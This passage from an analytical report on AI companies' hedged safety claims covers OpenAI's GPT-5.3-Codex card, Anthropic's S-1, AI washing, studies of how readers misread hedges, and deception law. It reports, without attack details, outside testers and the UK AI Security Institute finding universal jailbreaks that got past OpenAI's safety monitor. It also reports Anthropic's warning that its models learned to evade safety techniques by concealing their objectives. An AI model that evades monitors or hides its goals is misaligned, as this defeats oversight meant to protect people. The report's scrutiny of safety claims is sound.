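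The change from "capability" to "risk" matters too. Samadi explains that OpenAI's framework separates what a model can do from whether the safeguards reduce the danger enough, and that a model may cross a capability threshold while the decision to release it remains open. "High" refers only to capability. OpenAI doesn't always keep the two apart itself, since the card describes the same model as "High capability" in biology in one place and "High risk" in another.

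Unlike shorter accounts, Goldman correctly explains that the scale is OpenAI's own internal system, which prevents readers from mistaking "High" for an official grade, and that the company will not release a High model without safeguards. Goldman added more about the risk levels the next day.

In this case, the inflated claim overstated the model's danger rather than its safety. This did customers little harm, because OpenAI would have applied the same safeguards to a model that had definitely reached High. But it misled people who use such ratings to date AI progress or argue for new rules. An official who wrote in February 2026 that OpenAI had confirmed a High model would have been wrong, even though later models have gone well past that level. Whether the model had definitely reached High also matters in the dispute over whether OpenAI was obliged to apply extra safeguards against misalignment.

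A company can also benefit from exaggerating danger. A model good enough to worry security experts is presumably also good at writing code, which is what OpenAI was selling. There is no evidence that Altman shortened the claim for that reason.

### What the summary left out about the safeguards

Another claim in the same system card changed in the opposite direction. In the card's introduction, OpenAI writes that its protections rely on "a layered safety stack designed to impede and disrupt threat actors". OpenAI also published the introduction as a separate page on its main website. A journalist who read only that page would learn that the company was unsure about the rating, but not how well the safeguards had done in testing.

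One of the main safeguards is a monitor, called the Safety Reasoner, that reads prompts and answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. On a set of examples chosen to be difficult, it caught 77.8% of the dangerous prompts and 88.8% of the dangerous answers. OpenAI then arranged 3,526 hours of attacks on it by outside testers.

 

In the first campaign, testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on every forbidden request in a set. They spent 1,375 hours and found six that worked on all six requests they were given, plus 14 that worked on at least four. In the second, they looked for dangerous material that the monitor failed to block, and experts confirmed 132 cases. OpenAI concluded that the monitor "still requires iterative hardening", but that the jailbreaks were no reason to delay the release.

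OpenAI argues that these results show how much effort it takes to get past the monitor, but the average of one complete jailbreak per 229 hours is little help in estimating the effort needed by skilled attackers, who matter most. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. It needed only a single message from the user and, with up to 200 tries, succeeded on 77.8% of a set of forbidden requests. OpenAI itself observed that skilled groups found jailbreaks faster, while less skilled ones spent longer and found none.

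The company has a better argument in its other layers of protection. If someone gets past the monitor, the model may still refuse the request or the company may close their account, and 200 attempts at the same forbidden request would be fairly conspicuous. Together, the protections may well have been adequate. But a bank deciding whether to rely on them would want to know that a government team had beaten one of them in ten hours, and the introduction doesn't mention it.

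No sentence in the introduction is false, but a reader could take "designed to impede", which describes an intention, to mean "impedes". This is the third kind of inflation in the table, and it can happen without press coverage. Goldman then quoted OpenAI's description of its "most comprehensive cybersecurity safety stack to date", which compares the safeguards only with OpenAI's earlier ones and doesn't show how often they work. The article thus made the model sound more certainly dangerous, and the safeguards more dependable, than the card did.

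### Anthropic's words for the public and for investors

A company can also change a claim by writing it differently for different readers. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American law requires before a company first sells shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. Readers can therefore compare what the company tells investors about safety with what it tells everyone else.

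Anthropic described its safeguards more cautiously to investors than in its reply to a critic. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Anthropic responded by pointing to its tests for dangerous capabilities and to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards. That description is true of version 3.4, but it leaves out that the commitments on slowing down depend on what competitors do. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in the filing that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives. Anthropic added that its ability to measure how well the models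 are aligned "may decline as a result".

Two of Anthropic's leaders have described the danger more bluntly in public than the company's S-1 filing does. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, though he stressed that the risk from current models is low. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity between 10% and 25%. The filing mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found the references brief and impersonal and thought the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot".

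Nolan had the opposite reaction and called the warnings perhaps the wildest that any company going public has ever made. Both judgements are defensible, because Nolan compared the filing with other companies' prospectuses and Mowshowitz compared it with what Anthropic says elsewhere. The wording of the risk also changed in news coverage. Nolan describes a warning about advanced AI systems, particularly if people misuse them or let them act with little supervision. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) states under its headline that Anthropic "says its products could pose" such a risk, which attributes the danger to one company's products rather than to advanced AI in general.

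The two audiences also get different pictures of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. A reader of the safety policy would see an oversight body gaining influence. On the cover of the filing, Anthropic explains that the Trust can generally elect a majority of the board, but that a single share held by the founders' company will carry 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Anyone relying on the Trust as a check on management needs both documents to understand its power.

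Anthropic went further in slowing down than the filing had indicated. Mowshowitz read the filing as saying that the company would take no steps alone to pace its development, except letting in outside evaluators. Five weeks later, Anthropic announced that it was pausing the general release of new advanced models.

These differences don't show that one version is honest and the other isn't. Chakravorti (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that a prospectus is meant to tell investors what could go wrong for them. The company has good reason to list every risk it can think of, so a reader can infer very little about likelihood from the word "could" in a prospectus. When a company writes a statement to the press after a hostile resignation, it is under pressure to play risks down.

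The filing also gives Anthropic a reason to be more guarded in public. The company warned investors that its own statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". It also said its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. If later safety reports become vaguer, these pressures could be one reason, as could a real change in the evidence.

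### AI washing

Researchers and lawyers use the term "AI washing" for overstating what a company's AI can do or how well the company controls it. The name comes from greenwashing, the practice of exaggerating environmental virtues. Elsayed (2026), in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, divides it into four types:

- Marketing and branding: a company sells a product as "AI-powered" when it contains little or no AI.
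- Technical capability inflation: the product does use some AI, but the company presents it as far more capable than it is.
- Strategic signalling: a company announces AI projects or partnerships mainly for how they look.
- Governance and ethical washing: a company publishes principles for responsible AI without any process for carrying them out.

Elsayed considers the last type the most harmful, because the company gains trust by appealing to people's ethical concerns while doing little about the risks. It is also the type closest to voluntary safety frameworks. An example in the paper is an AI ethics pledge from a company with no policy, board or audits to support it.

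AI washing works because outsiders can rarely check the claims. Verifying them takes technical skill and access to a company's internal systems, and it gets harder as those systems become more complex. Elsayed argues that auditors can check environmental claims more easily. That contrast is probably too sharp, given how much greenwashing auditors have missed, but the point about access fits safety frameworks well. Nobody outside OpenAI could have known about the 132 misses if the company hadn't published them.

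The paper is conceptual, so it doesn't measure how common each type is, and its ranking of harms rests on argument rather than data. Enforcement so far has dealt with cruder cases. Hogan Lovells cites two firms, Delphia and Global Predictions, that paid a combined $400,000 in March 2024 to settle with the US securities regulator over claims about predictive AI capabilities that did not exist.

The cases in this section only partly fit the typology. The GPT-5.3-Codex rating resembles technical capability inflation, since people came to believe the model could do more than the tests had shown. But Elsayed describes a strategy that one company uses to seek an advantage, whereas several parties relayed this claim, and the company's own technical report was carefully worded throughout. The summary of the safeguards matches another practice in the paper, omitting limitations. It isn't governance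 washing, because OpenAI had real safeguards, tested them at length and published the failures later in the same document.

An accusation of washing is partly about motive, which outsiders can seldom prove. A critic who starts with how the wording changed from one document to the next will have evidence even if the company denies any intention to mislead.

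## How buyers, journalists and officials read hedged statements

Many readers of a hedged statement miss the hedge, or read it as stronger or weaker than the writer intended. Researchers have measured this with climate reports, food labels, advertisements and chatbot warnings. Professional readers have more time and better advice than the shoppers in these experiments, but their mistakes can be expensive.

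### Words for probability

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, gives its probability words fixed meanings. "Unlikely", for example, means a chance below 33%, and "very likely" means one above 90%. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a test of whether the public understands these terms. The researchers showed eight sentences from IPCC reports to 25 samples of people, in 17 languages, and asked what probability each sentence expressed. They received almost 11,000 usable responses.

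In every sample, people read the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC meant. The average answer for "very unlikely", which means less than 10%, was 41%, according to Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014). One group had the IPCC's table of definitions and still misread the terms. People did better when the range appeared next to the term each time, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

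Part of the problem was also that the definitions didn't match how people normally use the words. Budescu and colleagues drew up new ranges from American participants' answers and checked them against answers from British and Australian participants. The share of answers that fitted the definitions rose from 26% to about 40%, so most readers still had a different probability in mind.

AI companies use the same vocabulary. If members of the public read "very unlikely" in Anthropic's August risk report as they read it in the IPCC's reports, they will imagine a much larger risk than a specialist would. Safeguards that a company calls "very likely" to hold would also seem less dependable to them than the company means.

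### What readers infer from the choice of words

If an executive says that some of the company's models passed a safety test, listeners will conclude that others failed, although the sentence would also be true if all of them had passed. The philosopher Paul Grice called this kind of inference an implicature. Listeners assume that a speaker who could easily have said something stronger had a reason not to.

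Many implied assurances arise in the same way. When a company writes that a safety board reviews its releases, readers assume that the board can stop a release, because the review would otherwise hardly be worth mentioning.

Even two phrases for the same probability can lead to different inferences. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, reports eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one, 481 UK residents read forecasts that used either "unlikely" or "there is a small possibility", and took both phrases to mean a chance of roughly 20%. But 48% thought a scientist who said "unlikely" was disagreeing with other scientists, compared with 22% for "a small possibility".

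The researchers' explanation is that people often say "unlikely" to contradict someone who sounds too sure, so participants who read the word imagined a disagreement that the forecast hadn't mentioned. Participants also tended to associate "unlikely" with extreme outcomes. When asked to complete a forecast about sea levels, 60% of those given "unlikely" chose a rise that none of the climate models had produced, compared with 11% of those given "a small possibility".

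When Juanchich and colleagues put the phrases into newspaper headlines, the wording had a large effect on how much agreement people saw behind a forecast of warming in Australia, but only a small effect for a forecast of less rain in Africa. In another experiment, the wording changed perceived agreement but not how worried people were.

If a developer writes that it is "unlikely" that a model could help someone build a weapon, some readers may suspect that the testers disagreed. "There is a small possibility that it could" expresses about the same probability without suggesting disagreement, but it draws attention to the danger, so a company might be reluctant to use it.

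### Health claims on food labels

In 1999, a US appeals court criticised the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for restricting weakly supported health claims without considering whether a disclaimer could stop them from misleading people. Derby and Levy (2005) tested such disclaimers for the agency in *Effects of Strength of Science Disclaimers on the Communication Impacts of Health Claims*.

In the study, 1,920 consumers saw labels for orange juice, tuna, eggs and spaghetti sauce. Some labels had a plain claim, such as "Selenium may reduce the risk of cancer". Others added that the evidence was "promising but not conclusive", "limited and inconclusive" or "very limited and preliminary", or gave it a school grade of B, C or D. Participants then rated how certain the science was on a seven-point scale.

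Participants couldn't tell from the adjectives how strong the evidence was meant to be. The grades did help them put the claims in the right order, but people thought the science was more certain when a claim had a grade than when it had no disclaimer at all. A likely reason is that even a mediocre grade suggests somebody has examined the evidence.

The FDA's follow-up, *Experimental Study of Qualified Health Claims*, compared three sets of disclaimers on foods and supplements, and none fully worked. Disclaimers for the two weakest levels of evidence lowered people's ratings of the science, as intended. Disclaimers for the B level often had no effect, and on supplements a B grade raised the ratings. Every label in the graded version began with "FDA says that the science behind this claim is", which may have made a B look like an official recommendation.

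Packaging World's *FTC criticizes health claims* reports another study, by an industry-funded food information council, in which only 22% of consumers could put the disclaimers in the right order. Someone guessing would order three disclaimers correctly about 17% of the time.

These results suggest that readers notice blunt hedges but miss mild ones. In a safety framework, they would probably notice "we have not tested this" but might miss "our evidence is promising but not conclusive". The side effect of grades also matters for developers who rate their own models on a named scale, as OpenAI does, because readers may assume that an outside examiner gave the rating.

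### "Up to 47%"

Hastak and Murphy (2012), in *Effects of a Bristol Windows Advertisement with an “Up To” Savings Claim*, tested an even shorter hedge, “up to”, for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices misleading advertising. Interviewers in five shopping malls showed each of 360 homeowners one of three versions of a window advertisement, then took it away and asked how much people would save on heating and cooling, according to the advertisement.

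| Version of the advertisement | Answered "47%" | Answered "up to 47%" | Answered "25%" | Average saving they personally expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Up to 47%" | 45.6% | 26.3% | 0.9% | 37.1% |
| "47%" | 58.3% | 8.7% | 0.9% | 38.2% |
| "Up to 47%", with a note that the average owner saves about 25% | 36.5% | 29.6% | 26.1% | 36.2% |

Among people who saw "up to", more forgot the words than repeated them. The share who answered a flat 47% was lower among people who saw the words, but the difference was not statistically significant. With about 115 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect.

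The note about the average owner is the more worrying case, because it gave readers the figure they needed. Only about a quarter of them repeated it, and the average saving people expected barely changed. The note did help somewhat, halving the share who believed that all or almost all owners would save 47%, from 26.3% to 13.0%.

Hastak told Today that people had probably seen the words "up to" but were "so jaded in seeing these claims all the time" that they no longer treated them as a limit. The FTC concluded that advertisers should have evidence that buyers are likely to achieve the maximum under normal conditions.

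In AI safety, the nearest equivalent to a hedged claim in a window advertisement is a test score with a condition attached. GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, scored 80% on simulated attacks, with one success in 16 trials counting as a pass. If people read system cards as they read window advertisements, many will remember the 80% and forget the condition.

### Warnings on chatbots

Popular chatbots often have a line under the conversation saying that AI can make mistakes. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared that line with fuller warnings in an experiment with 500 American adults. Some participants saw only the standard line while reading example conversations about health. The rest first worked through a set of cards, each describing one risk with an example.

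The cards lowered average trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. Only people who already knew more about AI became more confident about deciding when to use it, while those who knew less lost trust without gaining that confidence. Every group saw some kind of warning, so the experiment doesn't show whether the standard line has any effect by itself. Participants also had to wait five seconds and answer questions about each card, which gave the cards an advantage over most disclaimers.

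Lower trust doesn't always change what people do. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner saying "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. Banners warning that the chatbot might agree with people even when they were wrong lowered trust slightly, but participants who saw them were no more willing to repair the relationship and remained about as convinced that they had been right. The data are consistent with a small effect on that conviction, but not a large one.

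The timing of a warning may matter. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested warnings that appeared while people were using a chatbot. Participants' overall trust changed little, but they looked at individual answers more critically. One said their trust was "still fairly high" but they were more aware of when to check. A general disclaimer at the front of a framework can't help readers in this way when they reach a claim on page 30.

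There is also weak evidence that a disclaimer can increase trust. In a small, exploratory survey of 52 people, reported in *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), some respondents took an AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty. The survey's measure of influence is doubtful, because people who saw no disclaimer still rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.12 out of 5, close to the overall average of 3.25.

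### Labels and seals for AI

There seem to be no published experiments on how people read the hedges in a safety framework or a system card. The closest studies are about labels on AI products, and their results conflict.

In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people in Germany and Austria invented smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light label for trustworthiness. Trust rose steeply from red to green. Participants knew that the label reflected seven European criteria. They didn't know how good a product had to be to earn a green light, but they relied on the label anyway. They rated products without a label about the same as those with a yellow one, so buyers may still place some trust in a company that publishes nothing about safety. Pfeuffer also cites earlier research in which people wrongly assumed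 that AI products already had safeguards.

Other researchers found much smaller effects. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through an automated adviser. They told some that an agency had certified the adviser, and others that a mathematical proof guaranteed it would respect their preferences. Neither assurance made a noticeable difference to trust. Learning whether the investment had succeeded mattered far more. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) also found that seals generally had no effect, except on people who trusted the institution that issued them. Participants preferred verification seals to the other types, even though they understood them less well.

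The design of the experiments may explain part of the conflict. Pfeuffer's participants saw red, yellow and green labels one after another, so the contrast was obvious, while each of Tausch's participants saw only one kind of adviser. If so, a label will influence buyers who are comparing several suppliers more than buyers who are looking at a single website.

A label's effect also depends on what it covers. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (2023), based on interviews and a Swiss survey, found that labels made people more willing to use AI, especially when the stakes were high. But the labels eased worries about privacy more than worries about how well the system worked, which are closer to what a safety framework deals with.

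This evidence applies best to people who come across a framework briefly or second-hand, through a headline or a product page. It applies less well to a procurement team or a regulator, who can reread the text and question the company. But skilled readers can misread hedges too. In the sea-level experiment, the 86% of participants who showed they could read the graph correctly still connected "unlikely" with impossible outcomes as often as the others did.

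### Buyers and their contracts

A buyer can collect a supplier's framework, certificates and questionnaire answers and still have no right to compensation if the product fails. That right usually depends on the contract, and suppliers promise much less in their standard contracts than on their public trust and safety pages.

In October 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* compared the terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI. All five companies supplied their services "as is", meaning with any faults, disclaimed warranties of quality, reliability and accuracy, and excluded most kinds of damages. According to the text, all five also limited their liability to $200 or the price paid, although the table marks only four as doing so. Anthropic went furthest in protecting itself, requiring businesses that used its models through its API to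 cover it against nearly any claim connected with that use, even if they had followed the rules.

The Future of Life Institute was arguing for legal duties on developers, so it had reason to stress how little developers promised. Its comparison is also three years old, and companies revise their terms. A buyer can use the comparison as a list of clauses to look for, but not as a description of any supplier's current contract.

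Such clauses are still common, though. In June 2026, the British law firm EM Law (2026) described typical disclaimers in contracts for AI services. The table sets some of them beside invented examples, on the left, of statements a buyer might have read first.

| On the supplier's website | In a typical contract |
|---|---|
| "Rigorously tested for accuracy" | No warranty that outputs are complete or accurate |
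| "Built for banks" | No warranty that the supplier trained the system for the customer's purpose |
| "Reliable around the clock" | No warranty that the service will be uninterrupted or free of errors |
| "Expert answers you can act on" | Outputs are not professional advice, and the customer alone must check them |

A buyer who reads only the left-hand column will expect protection that the contract removes, probably because they inferred a guarantee from the mention of testing. The two columns don't strictly contradict each other, since a supplier can test a system rigorously and still decline to guarantee the results.

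Under English law, a disclaimer between businesses may have to pass a test of reasonableness, and EM Law expects a specific disclaimer to be more likely to pass than a vague one. A customer who signs a statement that some outputs will be inaccurate may also be unable to sue over an inaccurate output later. Consumers have stronger protection, because a contract can't remove their legal right to digital products that are of satisfactory quality and fit for purpose.

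EM Law advises customers to start with how they will use the system. A company that drafts internal documents with AI can reasonably agree to check them itself, while one that relies on AI for recruitment or regulatory compliance needs more from the supplier. The firm also thinks a supplier that advertises a specialist tool should offer stronger protection than one that sells a general tool.

Suppose a bank wants a model to look for signs of money laundering, and the supplier's website says the model catches 95% of suspicious payments. The bank could ask the supplier to put that figure in the contract, for a named version of the model and a defined set of payments. If the supplier refused, the bank would learn that it is willing to advertise the figure but not to pay if the figure is wrong. The claim could still be true, because the supplier has a reason to refuse anyway: it can't control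 what payments the bank will process. A small company will find this harder, since it may have to accept the standard terms or go without the model.

### Journalists and the disputed headline

Journalists have to compress a framework, and any argument about it, into a headline, which leaves little room for hedges. On 10 February 2026, Fortune reported an allegation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied it. Fortune changed the headline the same day to make clear that the company disputed the allegation. It now reads *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

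Fortune also moved OpenAI's denial higher up and clarified why the company had added a statement about its framework to the model's safety report. The update note doesn't mention any new evidence. But readers who see a headline about a possible violation may wonder how serious it was, while the current headline makes clear that the violation itself is in question. The opening sentence still says that OpenAI "may have violated" the law, according to the watchdog. That is accurate, but the experiments on "up to" suggest that some readers will remember "violated" and forget "may have".

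The new headline is fairer to OpenAI, which would presumably prefer it. It puts the denial first, so someone who reads only the headline might think the company had answered the allegation. Readers can't tell from either headline who is right. People who shared the story early may have passed on the first version, so anyone who cites the story should check the update note.

Readers of the article can't settle the argument either. Nolan reports that OpenAI called its framework's wording "ambiguous", and quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who thought it wasn't. But the article paraphrases the framework's requirement and doesn't quote the disputed sentence, which is the most useful thing a reporter can include in a story about what that sentence means.

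Stanciuc's report on the Paris Call in November 2026, discussed earlier, takes another approach, pairing a critic's verdict on the framework with a fact that any reader can check in the text. The weakness is that one verdict on a whole text can hide its firmer parts.

### Officials

California's Senate Bill 53 requires a company to follow its framework. Nolan reports that the law, in force since January 2026, also forbids misleading statements about compliance, and that penalties could run into millions of dollars. An official enforcing the law has to read each hedge as a possible limit on a legal duty, so the outcome of a case can depend on a phrase that the company's engineers never argued about.

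This gives companies a reason to hedge more. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, says the law basically asks a company to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. A developer has fewer ways to break a vague plan than a precise one. The ban on misleading statements doesn't remove that advantage, because a vague plan can be honest.

Officials also hedge. The California Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state", but that it could neither confirm nor deny any investigation. The first remark isn't evidence for or against an investigation of OpenAI, since the office would probably have said the same about any company.

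The Paris Call treats companies' existing arrangements more as background. Outside evaluation has to fit those arrangements, so a company's current practice limits what the Call asks of it. California law, by contrast, bases a company's obligations on its published plan. The Call is little help to an official who wants to know whether a company has kept its word.

Lawmakers also write disclaimers for others to display. Ibrahim and colleagues point to bills in California and New York on companion chatbots, and note that recent proposals have focused on telling people they are talking to an AI. This kind of notice had no detectable effect in their experiment. It might still help someone who doesn't know they are talking to an AI, but it is unlikely to protect people from a chatbot that flatters them.

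Testing the wording first would take little work compared with requiring it everywhere. The FDA introduced its interim system of disclaimers for food labels in 2003, before testing the wording, and Derby and Levy reported two years later that shoppers couldn't tell the adjectives apart.

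## Deciding whether a hedged statement implies an assurance

A company can't prevent every misreading of its hedges, but adding a hedge doesn't free it from responsibility for a claim either. American law on deception has rules for telling the two situations apart, most of them from advertising and securities cases. A reader can apply them to a safety framework by asking five questions, in this order:

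1. What would a reasonable reader take from the whole text? If it is nothing beyond what the words state, there is no implied assurance to test.
2. Will readers see the hedge and understand it? If not, judge the statement as though the hedge weren't there.
3. Does the hedge narrow the claim or contradict it? A hedge that contradicts the claim doesn't rescue it.
4. Can anyone check what remains? If so, the company needs evidence for it. If not, it is probably puffery, praise too vague to rely on.
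5. Did the company know something that made the statement a half-truth? If so, the statement misleads even if every word is accurate.

A statement fails the test if reasonable readers would read it as an assurance the company has no grounds to give. That doesn't make it illegal, because a court would also ask whether the statement mattered to anyone's decision and whether the person complaining has a right to sue.

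### What the whole text conveys

The FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company intended to mislead. It looks at the net impression, which is the meaning a reasonable reader takes from the whole communication, including headings, pictures and small print. If a statement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the company is responsible for the false one.

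A demonstration can imply an assurance even if it contains no false sentences. In Protzmann's *AI Washing and the Law*, a lawyer at the National Advertising Division, which handles advertising disputes for American industry, gives the example of Google's promotional material for Gemini. The material faced questions for implying smoother real-time performance than the model might consistently deliver.

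If a company aims a statement at a particular group, the FTC also considers how a reasonable member of that group would read it. A sentence that is acceptable in a system card for security researchers can therefore be misleading on a product page for small businesses.

The FTC's rules are less certain to cover a safety framework than an advertisement. The best precedent is probably the privacy policy, another document that companies write themselves and few customers read. The FTC has brought many cases against companies that broke promises in their privacy policies. Materiality would be harder to show for a framework. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes didn't choose it for its biological weapons threshold, but a bank may well have chosen a supplier for its safeguards.

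### Whether readers see the hedge and understand it

Under the FTC's policy, accurate small print may not correct a misleading headline, because a reasonable person may read only the headline. For example, the window advertisements described earlier gave the average saving in a note, but most homeowners who were shown them still didn't repeat that figure.

Protzmann writes that a disclaimer has to be clear and close to the claim, but many hedges in AI frameworks are neither. A limit on scope may be in a footnote, or a definition twenty pages away may substantially narrow what a summary offers. These are real limits for a reader who knows the whole document, and the company can fairly point to them if that reader complains. They don't help the company much if it has published the summary by itself.

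Readers can notice a hedge without understanding it, so even a hedge in the same sentence as the claim can fail if it is written in jargon. When a text's implied meaning isn't obvious, the FTC can use consumer surveys to find out how people understood it. A company could run a smaller test before publishing by asking five people from the intended audience what they think the company is promising.

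### Whether the hedge narrows the claim or contradicts it

You can usually tell whether a hedged statement implies an assurance by writing the claim and the hedge as one sentence and checking that it makes sense. "Our filter blocks weapons questions in English" makes sense because the hedge only narrows the claim. "This car drives itself, and you must drive it" doesn't make sense because the hedge contradicts the claim.

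That second sentence resembles the case against Tesla. In 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused the company of misleading buyers by using the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" for systems that needed a driver's constant attention. Tesla pointed to its disclaimers that the features required active supervision and did not make the car autonomous. The department argued that such a disclaimer contradicts the name and so doesn't cure it.

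In December 2025, the department adopted an administrative judge's decision that the names were misleading. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days, but the department gave the company time to change its marketing first. In February 2026, the department announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences. Tesla sued that month to overturn the finding. By then Tesla was calling the other system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which puts the hedge in the name, where it is hard to miss.

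In a simpler example from Protzmann, Apple advertised some Apple Intelligence features as "Available Now" before releasing them. A footnote giving a later release date could not narrow the meaning of "now".

AI frameworks have contained hedges of this kind too. In its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023 and since replaced, OpenAI wrote that it would continue developing only models that it rated "high" or below after safeguards. But it made exceptions for "safety-enhancing development" and for cases where it could "reasonably assure" itself that continuing was safe. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer call the commitment "effectively toothless". The essay is part of a series by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligent AI to end in disaster. Their criticism is a little too broad,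 because the exception for safety work is an ordinary limit on the promise. But the second exception nearly cancels the promise, because it lets OpenAI continue whenever it is satisfied that doing so is safe, and so tells a reader hardly anything about when OpenAI would stop.

### Whether anyone can check it

The FTC generally doesn't pursue puffery, meaning obvious exaggeration that ordinary customers wouldn't take seriously. "We take safety seriously" is a typical example. Courts dismiss many investor complaints about vague optimism for a similar reason. It is hard to tell when praise becomes a statement of fact, and the best recent guide is a case about robotaxis.

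Investors in General Motors sued the company and its robotaxi subsidiary, Cruise, in December 2023. According to Law360's *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (2026), they challenged descriptions of the cars as "fully autonomous", "fully driverless" and "truly driverless", and the statement that the cars had achieved "Level 4 autonomy". Cruise argued that "fully driverless" and "Level 4" were interchangeable. In March 2025, Shalina Kumar, a federal judge in Michigan, ruled that they were not (Pao, Brien and Quinn, *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, 2026).

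"Level 4" comes from a scale of driving automation published by SAE, an engineering body, so the judge had a definition to compare the cars with. She let that part of the investors' case continue. She rejected the part about "fully driverless" because reasonable investors would have understood it to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car. According to Bloomberg Law's *GM's Cruise Must Battle Investors' Driverless Vehicle Claims* (2025), the investors hadn't shown that the phrase reasonably misled them into thinking no human was involved at all.

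The phrase "fully driverless" was safe in this ruling because its ordinary meaning was true. People often cite the ruling as a lesson about vague language, but the phrase isn't especially vague, since anyone could have looked into a Cruise car to see whether it had a driver. The ruling didn't establish that the "Level 4" claim was false, because it came at an early stage, when a judge decides only whether a case can go ahead.

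For AI companies, the nearest thing to "Level 4" is a statement that they are certified to ISO 42001 or meet its requirements, because an outside body defines the standard. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" are harder to place because OpenAI wrote the definitions and can change them. A court could reasonably use a company's own published definition as the benchmark, and the Californian law discussed below makes that more likely.

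Pao and colleagues, who are partners at the law firm Cooley, advise companies to use plain, non-technical language in public statements because critics will find it harder to measure against a legal or industry definition. They also suggest searching for words such as "all", "every" and "fully", which can make a general message testable. This may be good advice for a company that wants to avoid lawsuits, but it makes public statements less useful to everyone else. A buyer who notices that a supplier has replaced a defined term with a plainer one should ask whether the supplier still claims to meet the definition.

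If a statement can be checked, the next issue is evidence. Under an FTC policy from 1984, an advertiser needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. Lawyers call this substantiation. An advertiser who writes "tests show" must have those tests. For other claims, the FTC weighs several factors:

- the kind of claim and the kind of product;
- the harm if the claim is false and the benefit if it is true;
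- the cost of getting the evidence;
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field think reasonable.

For claims about severe AI risks, the harm factor greatly raises the evidence required, while the cost factor lowers it because some tests would be expensive or dangerous to run. The evidence also has to match the claim. Protzmann reports that the National Advertising Division questioned Microsoft's productivity claims for Copilot because they relied on users' perceptions, when the advertising suggested measured gains. A developer that writes "our safeguards prevent misuse" based on a staff survey would have the same problem.

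### What the company knew

A company that says nothing about a risk usually has more legal protection than one that tells only half of what it knows. In a 2024 case about Macquarie Infrastructure, the US Supreme Court ruled that pure silence doesn't break the main rule against misleading investors, but that a half-truth can. Saying "we believe" to investors also protects a company less than it seems to. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Court gave the example of a company that tells investors it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. Even if the belief is sincere, the statement could mislead investors, who would assume the belief had a better basis.

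In the Cruise case, one of the company's cars struck a pedestrian in October 2023 and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, and didn't mention the dragging. The company had to give regulators a full account, but the public learned of it only after California suspended Cruise's permit. Pao and colleagues write that the judge compared the two accounts and found that they differed enough for the investors to allege both that the public one was false and that Cruise knew it.

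AI companies will soon have more such pairs of accounts, because California requires developers to report serious incidents to officials within 15 days, and New York will require them to do so within 72 hours from January 2027. Pao and colleagues also describe a mismatch that can arise without an accident. Suppose a company's transparency report covers incident reporting for one family of models, but its chief executive tells investors that the company has robust incident reporting for every system customers build. Investors could check that statement against the report and would probably find it false.

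When a company publishes a hedged statement, most readers can't tell whether it implies an assurance, because the relevant facts are inside the company. They can still record the question as open and come back to it after an incident, a leak or a lawsuit.

### What California and New York prohibit

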